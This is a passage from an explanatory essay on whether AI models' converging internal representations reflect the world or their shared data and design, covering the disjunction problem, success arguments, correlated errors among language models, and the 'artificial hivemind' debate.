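Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a more basic problem. To engineers, a representation is any internal encoding that a network uses. Philosophers usually also require that it be *about* something and that it can be wrong. Suppose a network enters a certain state whenever it is shown a dog, and also when it is shown a horse in bad light. The state might represent dogs, in which case the horse caused a mistake, or it might represent "dog or badly lit horse", in which case there was no mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*,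 and correlations between states and inputs cannot solve it. Finding a second network that responds in the same way doesn't help, since the same question arises about its state.

Many philosophers answer Fodor that a state represents dogs if its function is to help the system deal successfully with dogs, a function it gets from evolution, learning or design. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying how the rest of a network uses a state, and what goes wrong when the state misrepresents something. They accept a weaker reading of the hypothesis, that models develop similar useful structures, but deny that the evidence supports the claim that models are recovering the structure of reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) likewise accepts that models' representations align but calls the Platonic explanation unmotivated.

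This criticism is right about what similarity scores can prove, but it matters less to someone who only wants to translate between two models. A reliable translation could be useful even if philosophers never agreed on what the models' states are about.

### Whether success shows accuracy

Agreement between models is one possible sign that they represent the world accurately, and successful prediction is another. Some philosophers have extended the miracle argument from theories to AI systems. They replace "approximately true" with "accurate", because a network, like a map, can be accurate without containing sentences that could be true. Their main example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. In a 2020 competition, its typical error for the protein's backbone was about a third of the runner-up's. They argue that this success would be surprising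 if AlphaFold 2 systematically misrepresented proteins.

To avoid the fallacy that critics find in the original argument, this version uses the success rate of a whole class of systems. Suppose 90% of accurate systems succeed, 10% of inaccurate ones do, and 30% of all systems do. If *p* is the share of accurate systems, then

0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.3,

so *p* is 0.25. The probability that a successful system is accurate is then 0.9 × 0.25/0.3, or 0.75.

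The philosophers who propose this argument claim only that it is as good as the argument about theories, and they note that opponents could take the comparison as a reason to reject both. The result depends heavily on how often inaccurate systems succeed. If they succeed 25% of the time instead of 10%, the same calculation gives a probability of only about 0.23. The experiments on small networks suggest that the success rate may be high for some tasks, since a transformer that predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly did not use Newton's law of gravity when it had to calculate forces.

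The argument is strongest for things close to what a system predicts, and weaker for the deeper causes on which rival theories disagree. AlphaFold 2, for example, could hardly do so well without accurate information about where a protein's atoms end up. But it need not represent the physical process of folding, which its task never required it to predict.

### Shared world or shared upbringing

If capable models are alike, it may be because they learn about the same world. But they also learn from much the same websites and have similar designs and training, which could also explain the likeness. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for humanlike systems and favor designs that suit the available chips, and that this could make models converge even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

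Comparing vision models with language models controls for some of this, since one kind learns from pixels and the other from words. The control is only partial because people choose what to photograph and what to write about, and they sort both by the same categories. Koepke and colleagues found broad agreement, which they say is to be expected given overlapping internet data.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, divide a representation into three parts: an object's attributes, such as being furry or having wheels; bias from the model's design and training; and noise from having too few examples. They assume the attributes are the same for all models. Subtracting each model's average representation, which removes some of the bias, increased agreement between models. Agreement was also higher for common English words than for rare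 ones, and the pattern suggested that noise is inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, as estimation error usually is with sample size.

More data makes models more alike, but both explanations of convergence predict this, so it can't show which is right. Two models that read the same texts will get closer to the statistics of those texts whether or not the texts describe the world correctly. Design also affects how alike models become. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports evidence of convergence among models trained to predict how a visual scene will change, along with limits that come from their architecture.

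### Agreeing on wrong answers

Mistakes are a better test of how alike models are, because the truth can't explain why two models give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines multiple-choice answers from two public collections. One had 71 language models and 14,042 questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the other collection, which had 349 models and usually more wrong answers per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

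Models from the same company or with the same basic design made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Some of this agreement may have causes other than shared training data. People and models are both more likely to choose a wrong answer when it is plausible, and the questions that good models still get wrong may be the ones with the most plausible wrong answers. A few questions may also have the wrong answer marked as correct, so that good models agree because they are right. Kim and colleagues' figures don't separate these causes from shared training data, but they show that models can become more accurate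 and more alike in their errors at the same time. Agreement between models therefore need not mean that they are right.

A second model's agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and, when wrong, are equally likely to choose any of the wrong options. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 1.3%, so an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. If instead both are wrong on 15% of questions and choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, both are right on 75% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 9%. An answer they agree on is then right only 89% of the time.

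Kim and colleagues simulated hiring using 20 language models that judged how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Each simulated firm picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had chosen applicants at random, about 0.3% would have got no interviews. With the language models, about 20% got none. This could reflect shared errors or real differences between applicants, since a weak applicant should do badly everywhere. But the ways the models' ratings differed from human ratings of the same résumés were also correlated.

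### Sameness in open-ended answers

When models agree on a question that has no correct answer, accuracy can't explain the agreement. Kim and colleagues cite work by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett, who found that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) also reported that different models give very similar responses. In its best-known example, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers seemed to fall into just two groups.

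Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reexamined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that the answers about time did not fall into two groups. They also criticized the use of answers to unrelated requests as the baseline for similarity, because any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor about time resembles a cake recipe, whoever writes them. With a fairer comparison, much of the sameness disappeared, but some remained. They leave open whether the hivemind is real.

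They also found that changing the instructions reliably made the answers more varied. Similar answers are therefore weak evidence of similar world models, because a model may be able to produce many metaphors for time but give the same one by default.
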